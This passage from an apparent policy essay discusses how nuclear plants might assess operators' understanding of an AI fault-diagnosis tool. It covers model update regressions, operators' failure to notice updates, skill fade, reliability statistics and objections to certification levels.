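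It would help if a vendor could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several warning signs on five updates of open models. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text more often helped. Retesting only the cases that were difficult for the old model would miss some of the broken ones. These signs require access to the inside of the model, which is a practical reason to report access even though access does not measure operators' understanding. The study covered fairly small models with any reasoning mode switched off, so the pattern may differ for the largest current models.

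Operators may not notice an update on their own. In the face-matching experiment, participants searched for matches to portraits from the American Civil War, using one of two face-recognition models chosen at random in each trial. After each trial they said whether the model had changed. They were right 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would give, although the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one only 20. The new model found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one, but the share of available matches that people identified rose only from 56% to 63%. A permanent change might be easier to notice than one that comes and goes between trials, but a plant should not rely on operators noticing it.

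Telling people about an update may not be enough either. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of a photo-identification website for two weeks. The users knew they could switch between an old and a new model, but they formed conflicting theories about which features each model used. Some thought the new one was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one used a wider range of features. A notice that reads only "new version installed" would leave operators to form similar theories about the pump tool.

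The plant should therefore run both versions on its library of cases before installing an update. It can first look for diagnoses that changed, which doesn't require knowing the true fault. If none of 299 representative cases changes, the update probably affects fewer than 1% of similar cases (again with 95% confidence), and operators can keep their level. If the new version makes new errors, the level should lapse until operators have learned about them and passed a short test. Fixed errors are less urgent, but operators who don't know about the fixes will keep doubting diagnoses that are now right.

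The NRC already asks for a new validation when a modification changes operators' tasks, makes those tasks more demanding, or could degrade performance by affecting displays and procedures. It may exempt minor changes that should have little or no effect on workload and the likelihood of error. An AI update may make operators more likely to act on a wrong diagnosis, even if it looks minor because the screens stay the same. Only a comparison of the two versions can show whether the exemption is justified.

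Changes at the plant, such as new pressure sensors or finer intake screens, can also move the error boundary and invalidate a level. A new operator starts at level 1 because nobody has tested them. If the plant's level is that of its lowest-level operator, one new recruit brings it down to 1 unless recruits have to work with a colleague until they pass the assessment.

Operators' skills also fade. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) warn that people struggle to retain skills for critical manual actions they seldom perform, and call for regular training and realistic simulation. NUREG-0711 requires a strategy for monitoring human performance so that safety does not decline over time. Yalim and Handley recommend assessing users over the long term while checking whether the model's performance has degraded. None of these sources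 reports how quickly an operator forgets an AI tool's weaknesses. A plant could begin with a short retest every six months and change the interval once it has its own results.

Even regular users may not have a stable mental model of a tool. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) found that long-term users of language models did not gradually refine one mental model. They might treat the same system as a calculator at one moment and a collaborator at the next. The paper describes this as a useful way to cope with the technology's flaws, and warns that designs that impose a single view may disrupt it. The finding concerns how people think of language models in general, not whether they can predict particular errors, but it suggests that an assessor should test an operator of a chat-based tool on more than one day.

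### Objections to using levels

Plant owners ultimately care about what the operator and the tool do together, so some people would measure that and ignore what operators understand. Stroeve and colleagues argue well for this view. They point out that an AI system's safety depends on how it interacts with people, procedures, other equipment and the conditions at the time. Their framework therefore assesses all of these together in critical scenarios, though it excludes adaptive and generative AI.

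Joint performance should count for more than a prediction test in deciding whether to allow a tool into service. An ordinary trial measures it poorly, because a trial of 25 diagnoses would contain about one error, too few to reliably distinguish a crew that accepts everything from one that catches most errors. The trial has to include errors deliberately, as the simulator sessions do. A prediction test can cover many more cases in the same time, and may show whether a crew failed because it did not know about debris or because it was too busy to check.

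At level 4 of the performance dimension, Steinmetz and colleagues already require measuring how well end users perform their own task. A plant can report both that result and the transparency level.

Another objection is that plants should buy reliable tools instead of testing operators on unreliable ones. Drivers, for example, do not need to understand electronic stability control. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that the NRC's new rule for advanced reactors, finalised in 2026, makes a related distinction between plants that can deal with an accident without their operators and plants that need them to act. This distinction affects how much human factors work the designer must do.

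This is a good reason to require less understanding when a tool is very reliable and the plant is safe without the operator's help. But that reliability is hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the pump tool is wrong less than once in 1,000 diagnoses, the plant would need nearly 3,000 confirmed diagnoses without an error. At 100 a year, that would take about 30 years, and a retrained version would need new evidence. Somebody has to know when to doubt the tool until it has such a record or the plant has a safeguard that works without the operator.

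The last objection is that a single level encourages box-ticking. A vendor whose contract requires level 3 has an incentive to teach operators the 30 test cases and nothing else. Managers may also stop asking about the tool once they have the certificate. Independent assessors and new test cases make coaching harder, and an expiry date forces the plant to repeat the assessment. But these measures cost money, and a plant that wants only the certificate will look for the cheapest way to get it.

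Stroeve and colleagues avoid part of the problem by rating ten areas separately as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. A plant could likewise rate understanding, surprises and access separately, without assigning an overall level. Levels still have one practical use, in rules such as "only operators at level 3 may stop the pump on the tool's advice without a second opinion." If the plant has to choose between publishing the level and the test results, it should publish the results, because readers can work out the level from them.
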